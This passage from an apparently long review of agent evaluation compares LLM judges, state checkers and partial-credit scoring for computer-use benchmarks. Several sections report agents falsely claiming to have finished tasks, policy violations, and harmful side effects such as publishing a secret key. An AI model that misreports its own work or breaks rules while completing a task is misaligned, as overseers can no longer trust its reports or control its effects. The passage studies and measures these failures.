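| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, but both automatic methods scored Qwen2.5-VL higher. Anyone who used either method to choose between the two agents would have chosen the wrong one.

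By these figures, the checkers missed 44% of successes, far more than the 15.5% to 24.6% in the review of WebArena-Lite. The experts' standards may explain part of the difference. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that the experts had passed and disputed eight of them. In one, the task was to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one pictured with a mobile screenshot. If such objections are right, some of the checkers' apparent misses were correct rejections, and the judges' true precision was probably even lower.

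On the same collection, WebJudge later reached a precision of 82.0% with OpenAI's o4-mini, close to the checkers' figure. But it rejected so many successful runs that its success rates differed from the experts' by an average of 10.5 points. With GPT-4o, its precision was only 73.7%, but the average difference was 5.9 points because wrong passes offset more of the wrong rejections. The o4-mini version would be better for selecting successful runs to train on, and the GPT-4o version for estimating a success rate.

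### A better design or a stronger model

Rosset and colleagues compared the three designs on CUAVerifierBench, which has 140 runs labelled by in-house experts and another 106 labelled by outside annotators hired through the company Browserbase. The error rates in the table are for the in-house set.

| Judge and its model | Kappa, in-house | Kappa, outside | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
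|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

With the stronger model, the WebVoyager judge accepted fewer failures but rejected 44% of the real successes, up from 24%. WebJudge also became stricter, and its in-house kappa fell. A more careful model may reject a run when the screenshots it receives don't prove success, in which case the judge needs better evidence.

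Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design. The in-house results support this conclusion, since the Universal Verifier leads by at least 0.21 when all three judges use GPT-5.2. The model appears to matter more on the outside set, where upgrading it raised the WebVoyager judge's kappa by 0.23, about as much as the remaining 0.22 gap between that judge and the Universal Verifier.

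A high kappa also doesn't guarantee an accurate success rate. The published error rates imply that about 57% of the in-house runs actually succeeded. The WebVoyager judge would have passed about 63% of the runs with GPT-4o and 36% with GPT-5.2, and the Universal Verifier would have passed about 39%. The Universal Verifier's passes are very likely to be right, but it fails about a third of the successful runs. On the outside set, only about 17% of runs succeeded. The Universal Verifier would have passed about 18%, and the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o about 65%.

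The Universal Verifier's kappas call for caution for two reasons. Its lead designer refined it over 32 experiments on the in-house set, so its kappa on that set partly reflects tuning. The outside annotators gave verdicts before and after seeing the verifier's reasoning, and its kappa with them rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The published 0.58 is much closer to the second figure. Before seeing the reasoning, the annotators had a kappa of 0.57 with one another, well above the verifier's 0.39 with them, so those first verdicts don't support Rosset and colleagues' claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

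The annotators may have deferred to the verifier, but they also had good reasons to change their minds. Of the 34 verdicts they changed, 31 went from success to failure. One annotator had passed an agent searching for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because it had set all the right filters, but the verifier's output identified a cheaper car in the same results. People can be lenient too, so their first verdicts are not a perfect standard.

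### Why judges accept failed runs

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs from websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of runs. On 284 hard runs, most of which the annotators had disagreed on, its accuracy fell to 69.7%. About 70% of these hard runs were failures, so a judge that marked every run a failure would have done about as well.

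Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one across all the judges, and about two to one among the strongest. The most common mistake was passing an incomplete task, often one the agent had reported as finished. Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, caught only 1.5% of the hard failures.

To find out why a confident claim of success can fool judges, Sun, Cheng and colleagues changed what the judges received. Different selections of screenshots changed 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge on the same input. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. They infer that judges are fooled because they rely more on the agent's account than on the screenshots.

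The experiment supports only part of this explanation. The judges normally received the last five screenshots, so the text was their only record of earlier steps, and any careful reader would do worse without it. Removing the agent's reasoning but keeping its actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, so most of the information lost with the text was about the agent's actions rather than its claims.

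A majority vote among the top three judges scored only about one point higher than the best single judge, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. More thinking time helped weak judges but made little difference to the strongest. Cost is another limit, since judging the full set once with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100.

The team also trained a 9-billion-parameter judge, OS-Shepherd, which could do the same work for $1.36. Training raised the share of hard failures it caught from 14.1% to 57.6%, but lowered the share of hard successes it accepted from 97.7% to 66.3%. Much of the change therefore came from the judge becoming stricter overall.

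A lenient judge raises the scores of weak agents most, as a lenient checker does. On WebVoyager tasks, the benchmark's own judge passed 74.6% of runs by Fara-7B, a small computer-use model, and 90.6% of runs by an agent built on GPT-5. When Rosset and colleagues rescored the runs with the Universal Verifier, the rates fell to 37.9% and 71.0%, and the gap between the agents grew from 16 percentage points to 33. The Universal Verifier is strict, so the true rates may be higher than these.

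### Judges that inspect the machine

Even a model that reads screenshots perfectly can't tell whether an agent saved a file if no screenshot shows it. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) had five older models judge success from only the instruction and the final screenshot. GPT-4o agreed with the official verdict on 91% of macOS tasks, but only 77% of OSWorld tasks and 71% of Windows Agent Arena tasks. Sumyk and Kosovan point out that many tasks depend on hidden settings or background changes.

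Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a judge that can look for missing evidence itself. After a run, VeriCUA explores the machine with tools that can read but not change it. If the task was to save a note, it first finds out where the app stores notes, then writes the requirements and opens the stored file or queries the database. The agent's statement that it saved the note can guide the search but can't prove success. VeriCUA needs one lasting record to confirm a requirement and two separate pieces of evidence to reject it. It abstains if the evidence is insufficient for either.

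The team compared it with a judge that receives screenshots and with checker programs that a model writes for each task. All three methods used Gemini 3 Flash.

| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, screenshot judge | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| False-positive rate, generated checker | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| False-positive rate, VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
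| Runs VeriCUA decided | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| VeriCUA's accuracy on those runs | 95.1% | 88.7% | 91.6% |

VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of agents' false reports that they had finished. These results count its abstentions as failures, which keeps false positives low but misses some successes. On OSWorld, it accepted 71.3% of successful runs, compared with 75.0% for the screenshot judge. The reference verdicts came from the benchmarks' own checkers, so a judge that reads the same files has an advantage in matching them, even when those verdicts are wrong.

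VeriCUA can also review a stored recording, though it then has no files to open. It judged 70.4% of the hard runs from OSReward correctly, and 73.1% with a stronger Gemini model. The same upgrade lowered the accuracy of CUAJudge, which checks key points against sampled screenshots, from 63.4% to 62.7%. This is further evidence that the benefit of a stronger model depends on the judge's design.

### Checkers that a model writes once

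Inspecting the machine after every run is slow. A model can instead write a checker program once and reuse it, but the program may contain facts that were true only at the start of the first run. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem by changing the starting data while keeping the instruction and the program the same.

One task is to assign a garden plot to Rashida and keep its initial status. The status was "Active" when the model wrote programs to check the task, and one program stored that word instead of reading the current status. When the plot started as "Dormant", that program rejected agents that correctly left the status unchanged and accepted a run that wrongly changed it to "Active".

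Most of the 96 programs written by the model DeepSeek Flash did better. With the original data, 89 judged every outcome in the main test correctly, and 83 did so after the change. A benchmark's makers could find faulty programs by running this kind of test before release.

Ning and colleagues also compared the programs with a model that inspected the site's data afresh for each verdict. On tasks that involved whole collections of items, the programs accepted only 3.5% of failed runs, while the model accepted 31.7%. But the programs also accepted fewer correct runs, 77.8% compared with 98.6% for the model. On a sample of ordinary runs, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 99.0%, compared with 92.1% for the programs. The median time per verdict was 0.58 seconds for a program and 20.69 seconds for the model, and a program written with DeepSeek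 Flash recovered its cost after about 12 uses.

### Choosing between a judge and a state check

State checks work better than a language-model judge when a benchmark's makers control the site and can describe the correct result exactly. If the task is to order two blue kettles on a simulated site, the order record shows whether the agent did so, regardless of what the agent wrote. A judge would add cost and random variation, and might mistake kettles left in the basket for a completed order.

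A language-model judge is better than a state check when the correct result can't be specified exactly or the state can't be read. It can accept a summary in any wording, assess whether a slide looks right, and review an old recording after the machine is gone. It can also detect harm that the benchmark's makers didn't foresee, such as when an agent put a car part in the basket although the user only wanted to compare delivery times. A state check would catch this only if someone had thought to include the basket.

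Where a benchmark can use both a checker and a language-model judge, people can read the runs on which the two disagree. On WebArena and VisualWebArena, the experts' success rate for each agent was at least as high as the checker's and no higher than the GPT-4o judge's. But on WorkArena++, the experts' rate was higher than both for two of the four agents, so people should also read a sample of the runs on which the two methods agree.

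On live sites there is often only a judge, and a sample of human verdicts can then correct its score. Rearranging the formula for recorded success gives:

true success = (recorded success − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

For the original WebVoyager judge on the outside set, the corrected score is (0.65 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.60), or about 18%. If the false-positive rate estimated from the sample had been 55% instead of 60%, the corrected score would have been 30%. The same five-point error would change the Universal Verifier's corrected score by only about six points. Makers of a more lenient judge therefore need more human verdicts to correct its score with any confidence.

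## Final result, process and partial credit

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the 9:15 train to London on Friday. The agent buys a ticket for the 9:45 by mistake, notices, cancels it for a £10 fee and buys the right one. Another agent chooses the right route, date and train but stops at the payment page. Whether these runs count as successes depends on what the benchmark is designed to measure.

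| Measure | Buys the wrong ticket, then the right one | Stops at the payment page |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent reach the goal? | Yes | No |
| Did it reach the goal acceptably, with no other purchases or fees? | No | No |
| How much of the goal did it reach (route, date, train and payment, a quarter each)? | 100% | 75% |

A checker that tests only for a valid ticket on the 9:15 would pass the agent that bought two tickets and would not detect the £10 fee. A partial score, the share of a task's required parts that a run completed, would not detect the fee either. It would also give the other agent 75%, although the user has no ticket.

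### Why long tasks have partial scores

Agents complete fewer tasks as the tasks get longer, even if no single part is harder. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a 90% chance of passing one stage and an 80% chance of passing the next, which should complete both 72% of the time. If a task had 27 parts and an agent had an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it would complete the whole task in only 25% of runs. An agent with an 80% chance on each part would complete about 0.2% of tasks, and one with a 70% chance would complete almost none. If a benchmark counted only complete successes, its scores could not distinguish these two weaker agents.

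*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models on 46 long command-line tasks. In 62.8% of the runs, the agent made some progress without finishing. Scoring only complete success would not distinguish these runs from runs in which the agent achieved nothing. The models' rankings by complete success and by average partial score also differed, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

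### OSWorld 2.0 at its release

*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the tasks in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about 318 tool calls (single actions such as a click or a command) per task, compared with about 30 on the original. In one workflow, the agent has to file an expense claim using the company's guidelines, amounts from receipts and bank records, and the employee's details from an earlier report. It also has to respond to an email that arrives while it is working and ask the user about an inconsistency.

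Tasks have about 27 weighted checkpoints on average. Programs test most of them by inspecting the files, records and settings the agent leaves behind. Language models judge the rest, such as whether an email suits its context, and these checkpoints account for 11.5% of the total score. Under the strict measure, an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the weighted share of checkpoints it passes, averaged over all tasks.

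When the benchmark was released in June 2026, the best system was Claude Opus 4.8, which completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model had scored 83.5% on the corrected version of the original OSWorld. The last column of the table is calculated from the two published scores.

| Model, with up to 500 steps | Complete success | Partial score | Average score on unfinished tasks |
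|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per step | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3, one action per step | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

Success rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models compared completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks. On the expense claim, for example, an agent might read the rules, check the bank charges and submit the form, but make wrong entries or leave out documents.

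Partial scores miss much of the difference between the strongest agents. Claude Opus 4.8's partial score was only five points higher than GPT-5.5's, but it completed almost 60% more tasks. It also generated about six times as many tokens per task. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that extra computation mostly increases partial progress rather than the number of completed tasks, and that Opus's advantage over GPT-5.5 is in turning that progress into completed tasks.

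Publishers disagree about which score to put first. Epoch AI charts complete success and keeps the partial score in its data file, while Steel's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard ranks systems by partial score because it distinguishes between them better. This makes partial score useful for tracking progress, but the differences it shows may not reflect differences in the ability to finish a task.

### How two agents can swap places

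GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 change places in the table when both can take several actions per step. Opus completed more tasks, but GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score. The two measures are linked as follows:

partial score = complete success + (1 − complete success) × average score on unfinished tasks

For Opus, this gives 0.182 + 0.818 × 0.375, or 48.9%. For GPT-5.5, it gives 0.130 + 0.870 × 0.420, or 49.5%. GPT-5.5 finished fewer tasks but scored slightly higher because it got further on the ones it didn't finish.

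A difference of 0.6 points is too small to show that GPT-5.5 makes more progress. Opus's lead in complete success is about six tasks, so chance could explain some of that too. The two measures can also rank two settings of the same model differently. On Snorkel AI's later *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, where the top entry completes 44.3% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed more tasks with "high" reasoning effort than with "xhigh" (36.9% versus 33.3%) but had a lower partial score (68.9% versus 73.1%).

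The better measure depends on what happens to unfinished work. A company that lets an agent file expense claims unattended needs to know how many are complete. If an employee reviews and finishes each claim, partial progress may save time, but perhaps not in proportion to the score, because an employee who doesn't know which of the 27 parts are wrong may have to check them all.

### What the weights assume

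The simplest partial score gives every checkpoint the same weight. This assumes that all parts are worth the same to the user and that their values add up, so an expense claim that is 80% complete is worth 80% of a whole one. But if the finance department rejects any claim without a receipt, a claim that lacks only the receipt is worth nothing until someone adds it. Equal weights also make the score depend on how finely the benchmark's makers divide the work. If they count ten form fields separately and submission once, filling in the form counts ten times as much as submitting it.

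*OSWorld 2.0* gives its checkpoints unequal weights. Two annotators check that the weights are balanced and that each checkpoint represents meaningful progress, a check that relies on their judgement of what matters.

*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer infrastructure, instead calculates weights from the results. A check's weight is 1.1 minus the share of recorded attempts that passed it. If 92% of attempts pass a check, its weight is 0.18, and if none do, its weight is 1.1. An agent that passes seven checks weighted 0.18 each but fails an eighth weighted 1.1 would score about 0.53, compared with 0.875 if all eight had equal weights.

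Weighting checks by difficulty separates strong agents from weak ones, but an easy check can still be important. If almost every agent avoids deleting a customer's records, a check for this would have little weight, even though a failure would be disastrous. The weights also depend on which agents the developers happened to test.

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, deals with this by giving a score of zero to any agent that fails a mandatory requirement. In tasks with a single request, the main decision and the required actions together account for 50% to 60% of the score. A train-booking benchmark could similarly give no credit unless the agent buys the right ticket, then use the remaining marks to distinguish efficient runs from wasteful ones.

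### Measuring progress during a run

Checkpoints on the final state can show which parts of the result are missing, but not where the agent went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks the agent's progress through the run. It has 305 desktop tasks with 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. People spent over 5,000 hours producing 67,264 labels for recorded runs. For each step, they marked which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

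A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, applies the same scheme to new runs. It matched the human labels 94.1% of the time on whether the agent completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% for a second person. It was much worse than people at judging whether a subgoal was possible and whether a step made progress, so the results about individual steps are less reliable than the completion figures.

Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of tasks, compared with its 83.4% success rate on OSWorld. These tasks involve an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on unusual versions of Linux, so the difference doesn't show that checking the process lowers scores.

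Comparisons within the new benchmark are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed 74.8% of tasks, about three fewer than Opus 5, but it completed 93.1% of feasible subgoals while Opus 5 completed 85.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, so it scored its own runs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues are reassured that it ranked itself below four Claude models, but that ranking counts only whole tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models have the three highest subgoal scores, so the judge could still be favouring its own family on that measure.

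The step labels also show wasted effort that a final check would miss. In one run, Opus 5 completed all the subgoals but at one point spent 59 steps on actions irrelevant to the task. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.9 steps per completed subgoal, compared with 9.9 for Claude Sonnet 5.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) collects similar information without human labels or a judge. Its benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on ten simulated sites. As the agent clicks and types, the site records the agent's higher-level actions, such as running a search or opening an item's page. One task is to react to a colleague's message with a fire emoji. An agent that never finds the message and one that finds it but picks the wrong emoji both fail, but they need different improvements.

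WebStep therefore reports separate rates for exploration and execution success. Exploration succeeds if the last item page the agent opened before the task's final action was the right one. Execution success is the share of runs with successful exploration in which the agent then completed the task.

| Agent | Final success | Exploration | Execution after successful exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
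| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% |

The three small agents have almost the same final success rate. UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl but was less likely to complete the task after finding it. A developer might therefore train GUI-Owl to search more thoroughly and UI-TARS to complete its final actions. However, part of the difference in execution rates could come from the tasks, because each agent's rate covers only the runs in which it found the item. If UI-TARS found the item in some harder tasks where GUI-Owl did not, those tasks would lower UI-TARS's execution rate.

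### Routes that the subgoals leave out

Scoring an agent against subgoals written in advance can penalise it for doing the task another way. Suppose one subgoal is to open a spreadsheet program and another is to sort a column there. An agent that sorts the file with a script misses both, but the user gets the same file. Mind2Web has an extreme form of this problem because it compares the agent's actions with recorded ones. Broader subgoals reduce the problem but don't remove it.

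*OSWorld 2.0* mostly avoids penalising valid alternative approaches by testing only the final state, with no required order of steps. When trial runs reveal acceptable results that the checkpoints would reject, its developers loosen the check if there are a limited number of such results. Otherwise, they narrow the instruction or remove the task. This makes the scoring fairer but also favours tasks with few right answers.

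Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that computer tasks often have several solutions. They kept only tasks in which each subgoal depends on the earlier ones, so an agent following the planned route could not skip any. But a task could still have a different route with its own steps. A language model wrote the subgoals and named an application for each. People corrected them, but an agent that uses a different application could still lose credit.

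In WebStep, the exploration rate depends on which item the agent reached, regardless of whether it searched, filtered or browsed to get there. The objection applies more strongly to the benchmark's skill analysis, which compares each run with a shortest solution. If that solution uses the search box and the agent finds the item by browsing, the benchmark counts the search skill as unused. Chung and colleagues say that these solutions are not the only valid ones. A low skill rate can therefore reflect either a weakness or a different strategy, and a developer should check whether the agent also failed those tasks before training it to search more.

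### Side effects that checkers missed

A correct run makes the requested change and leaves everything else as it was. An agent's unusual route to that result may be harmless, but an extra purchase is not. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested whether the two benchmarks' checkers reject runs with unwanted changes. He took runs known to be correct, added an unwanted change to each, confirmed from the stored data that it had taken effect, and ran the checker.

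In AppWorld, agents operate simulated everyday apps through API calls. One task is to request money from three colleagues who have not paid their share of a work dinner. The checker passed a run that sent one colleague the same request twice, because it matched each new request to a person who owed money but did not count the requests. Another checker passed runs that added the same song to a queue twice. Repeating the last change had a real effect in five of the 16 task templates Abrich examined, and the checkers missed the repeat in these two. With a count added, the two checkers rejected all six duplicates and still accepted all six correct runs.

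WorkArena's checker compares the requested fields of a form with the correct values and relies on a script in the page to detect changes to any other field. But the script's record of these changes is usually lost when the agent submits the form and a new page loads. When the checker ran only after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which the agent had also filled in a field the task didn't mention. Running it after every entry caught many of these changes, but it still passed all eight runs in which the extra entry came last and was in a text field or a field that links to another record.

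The same checkers were good at detecting missing or incorrect work. They rejected 252 of 261 runs with such faults, and in the other nine the omission was harmless because the field already had the right value. This is consistent with Dong and colleagues, who found no wrong verdicts among 24 recorded WorkArena failures. Even a checker that is right about almost every run it fails can miss unwanted changes in the runs it passes.

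Abrich designed the changes after reading the checkers' code, so his results show that the checkers have gaps, but not how often agents make changes that the checkers miss. Agents made a payment request in 249 of AppWorld's published runs from 2024. They repeated one in 29 of those runs, all of which failed anyway. Abrich's company develops tools that check the effects of automated actions, so it has an interest in the problem, but he has published the code and evidence.

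Comparing the whole final state with the expected one would catch more side effects than a separate count for each task. In the train example, it would reveal the cancelled booking and the fee. Benchmark makers would have to ignore data that vary, such as the time of purchase, and allow for tasks with more than one correct final state.

*OSWorld 2.0* has separate checks for some serious side effects and reports them apart from the score, so a high score does not mean that an agent avoided such damage. In one run, an agent published a project on a code-sharing site together with a secret access key. In another, an agent with about 398 megabytes of free disk space downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

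### Completion within policy

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) has 375 tasks on three workplace applications. The tasks come with rules, such as asking before deleting a customer's record or not inventing data to fill a form. The main measure, completion under policy, counts a run as successful only if the agent completes the task and breaks none of the rules.

In this earlier experiment, three agents built on GPT-4o completed an average of 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% within policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. Agents completed 18.2% of tasks within policy when one rule applied and 7.1% when five or more did. These rates count a task as successful if any of three attempts succeeded, so they overstate how often a single attempt would succeed.

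A small gap between the two rates doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is careful. The weakest agent completed 12.8% of tasks and 10.3% within policy, a smaller drop than the other agents had. Levy and colleagues attribute this to the agent rarely getting far enough for the rules to apply.

More recent models also break rules in runs that count as successes. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes that τ-bench recorded for customer-service agents. These violations include unwanted changes to data and statements to the customer that don't match what the agent has seen and done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes successes with violations from false reports of success, where the agent did not do the task at all.

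Scoring acceptability is fair only if the agent could know what was acceptable. Levy and colleagues included the rules in every observation, so an agent that deleted a record without asking broke a rule it had been given. An agent should know without a written rule not to send a colleague the same payment request twice. The train booking is less clear, because some users would accept a £10 fee to secure a seat before the train sold out, while others would want the agent to ask first. If a benchmark's makers want to fail the agent for the cancelled ticket, they should state in the instruction that it may buy only one ticket.

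## How closely simulated pages resemble real interfaces

Most benchmarks that check an agent's work with a program use simulated sites, which their makers can control and reset. Zhou and colleagues kept WebArena off the live web because CAPTCHAs and changes in content and settings would make it unfair to compare agents tested at different times. But an agent that can buy a kettle in a simulated shop may not be able to buy one in a real shop if the two shops differ in ways that affect the agent.

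### Six kinds of resemblance

A benchmark's copy of a railway booking site can resemble the original in several ways. It can have the same layout, colours and fonts, and its controls can work the same way, such as a pop-up calendar for picking dates. It can offer the same functions, including refunds and seat changes as well as simple purchases. Its data can be as extensive and untidy as the original's, with thousands of trains and several spellings of the same station. Its pages can load as slowly and its payments can fail as often. It can also interrupt users as often with cookie notices, advertisements and requests to log in.

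A copy can be close to the original in one of these respects and far from it in another. For example, a copy of a railway's site might look identical but have only three trains in its database, or it might offer every ticket the railway sells but never load slowly. The main designs differ in which respects they reproduce closely.

MiniWoB++ resembles real sites least. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) classifies its pages as toy interfaces. WebArena runs open-source software that real shops, forums and code-hosting sites also use, and fills it with data from real sites. Its controls and functions are therefore those of real software, though a large retailer's site may work differently.

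REAL recreates eleven specific websites with fixed data and checks results with scripts and a language model, according to *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025). *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) gives three examples: Omnizon copies Amazon, Udriver copies Uber and NetworkIn copies LinkedIn.

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six simple apps that don't copy any product: a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. Researchers can change the apps' appearance and contents by editing a text file. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to generate whole websites and add some of the nuisances of the real web.

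| Design | Appearance and controls | Functions and data | Faults and interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ | Tiny pages with simple controls | Enough for a short task | Almost none |
| WebArena | Software that real sites use | That software's functions; about 90,000 shop products | None added |
| REAL | Replicas of eleven known sites | Fixed data | None added |
| OpenApps | Purpose-built apps with adjustable styles | Basic functions; adjustable text | Misleading text, but no faults |
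| WebForge | Generated pages modelled on real ones | No server; at most hundreds of products per site | Pop-ups, cookie notices and delays |

Researchers often sum up a benchmark's realism in a single label. Bai and colleagues mark WebArena as realistic in a comparison of benchmarks, while Yuan and colleagues call it unrealistically clean. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the first is about the interface and the second is about what goes wrong while an agent uses it.

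### Why resemblance needs testing

The argument for testing resemblance has three premises. The first is that a simulation supports conclusions about real sites only if it keeps the features that affect agents' success. The second is that some differences between simulated and real sites affect success, and the third is that people can't reliably tell which ones do by looking. If all three are true, a benchmark's makers have to measure the effect of each difference rather than rely on the pages looking right.

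To rank agents correctly, a simulation only has to keep the interface features that affect some agents more than others. If pop-ups lowered every agent's success rate by ten percentage points, a benchmark without them would overstate how well agents do but still rank them correctly. A buyer could use it to choose between two agents, but not to judge whether either was good enough.

The second and third premises are empirical. People are poor judges of the third because they notice what would trouble a person. A dark colour scheme or a crowded page hardly slows most people down, so a designer might leave either out of a simulation without much thought.

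Simplified pages also have the advantage of isolating causes. Bai and colleagues point out that realistic sites bring uncontrolled variation, so when an agent fails, researchers can't easily tell whether it misread the page, planned badly or met a slow response. Ullrich and colleagues add that copies of full websites are too complicated to alter systematically. One WebArena site can also need over 100 gigabytes of memory, while OpenApps needs less than 10 megabytes, so researchers can run thousands of versions of it.

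Experiments on simple pages can show that a fault causes agents to fail, but that fault may be rare or have little effect on real sites. If adding one fault to a simple shop halves an agent's success rate, researchers still need to know how often real shops have that fault and whether they offer ways around it that the simple shop lacks. The most useful experiments therefore change one feature at a time and keep the task the same.

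### Faults and delays

Kara and colleagues tested the effect of faults without building a new benchmark. They put a proxy, a program that passes traffic between a browser and a website, in front of WebArena, REAL and the live sites of WebVoyager. The proxy can delay a page, replace it with an error message or insert something into it, without changes to the agent or the website. It imitates a network error by waiting ten seconds and then showing an error page, and a server error by returning 500, the standard code for a fault on the website's side. A person would usually reload the page in both cases.

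Kara and colleagues ran 660 WebArena tasks, all 112 REAL tasks and all 643 WebVoyager tasks. They used a different agent for each benchmark, but all three used GPT-4o. They then repeated the tests with an added instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

| Success rate | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
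| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

Network errors removed at least 70% of the successes on every benchmark. The WebArena agent usually gave up, averaging 3.2 steps instead of 12.6. The instruction to refresh recovered almost all of the lost successes on WebVoyager and some of them on WebArena, which suggests that these agents could deal with the fault but didn't try unless told to. The recovery from WebVoyager's server errors is less certain, because the paper's text gives a far smaller gain than its table. On REAL, the instruction made little difference to network errors, with four successes when it was given and five when it wasn't.

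The harness also affected the results. WebVoyager's agent goes to Google when it encounters an error, so it could often continue by another route after a server error, but this didn't help when the network itself seemed to be down.

A third fault delayed a page's scripts by ten seconds, which can leave buttons visible but unresponsive. It had almost no effect on WebVoyager but did more harm on WebArena and REAL. Kara and colleagues explain that WebVoyager's live sites load many scripts, so delaying five of them changes little, while the simulated sites in the other two benchmarks load few, so the same fault disrupts them more. The effect of a delay also depended on the software that controlled the browser. Agents using one program did worse when delays exceeded five seconds, while those using another did worse only beyond 30 seconds.

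These results support the premise that faults affect success, but they overstate how much a fault-free benchmark exaggerates agents' success, because they cover tasks in which the proxy caused a fault. Most visits to a working website don't involve one. The studies that Kara and colleagues used to choose common faults date from 2005 to 2011. GPT-4o is also old by 2026 standards, and its successors may reload a page more readily.

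### Six disturbances on the same sites

Bai and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on StressWeb. They wrote the tasks first, then had a coding agent build websites to support them, and people checked the sites. To compare several kinds of disturbance, they had each model attempt every task on the clean sites and on six disturbed versions. The table shows the average score across the eight models. Scores are the share of checkpoints passed, so they include credit for partly completed tasks and are not success rates.

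| Version of the site | Checkpoints passed | Average steps taken by people |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.9% | 7.0 |
| Hidden, decoy and broken-up elements in the DOM | 49.8% | 7.0 |
| Actions fail at random, 35% of the time | 46.1% | 10.3 |
| Text resized, elements tilted or moved | 45.8% | 7.0 |
| Pop-up windows | 43.0% | 9.7 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31.3% | 7.8 |
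| Some buttons need a double click, with no explanation | 26.2% | 7.7 |

The human participants, all computer science graduate students, passed every checkpoint in every version. Requiring a double click added less than one step for them but halved the agents' score. This small change hurt the agents more than tilting the elements or making a third of all actions fail, which few designers would guess.

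Part of that damage may come from the 100-step limit. On the sites with unexplained double clicks, the models averaged 82 to 98 steps, so many runs must have ended at the limit. Some agents might have worked out the rule with more steps, but they already had far more time than people needed, and a user would be unlikely to wait longer.

The disturbances also changed how models compared. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were about equal on the clean sites, scoring 55.5% and 55.0%. GPT-5.2 led by 7.5 points when elements were tilted or moved, and Opus led by 10 points when the page included an explanation of the double click. A benchmark with only clean pages would not have shown either difference. Simplified pages can therefore fail to meet even the weaker requirement for rankings.

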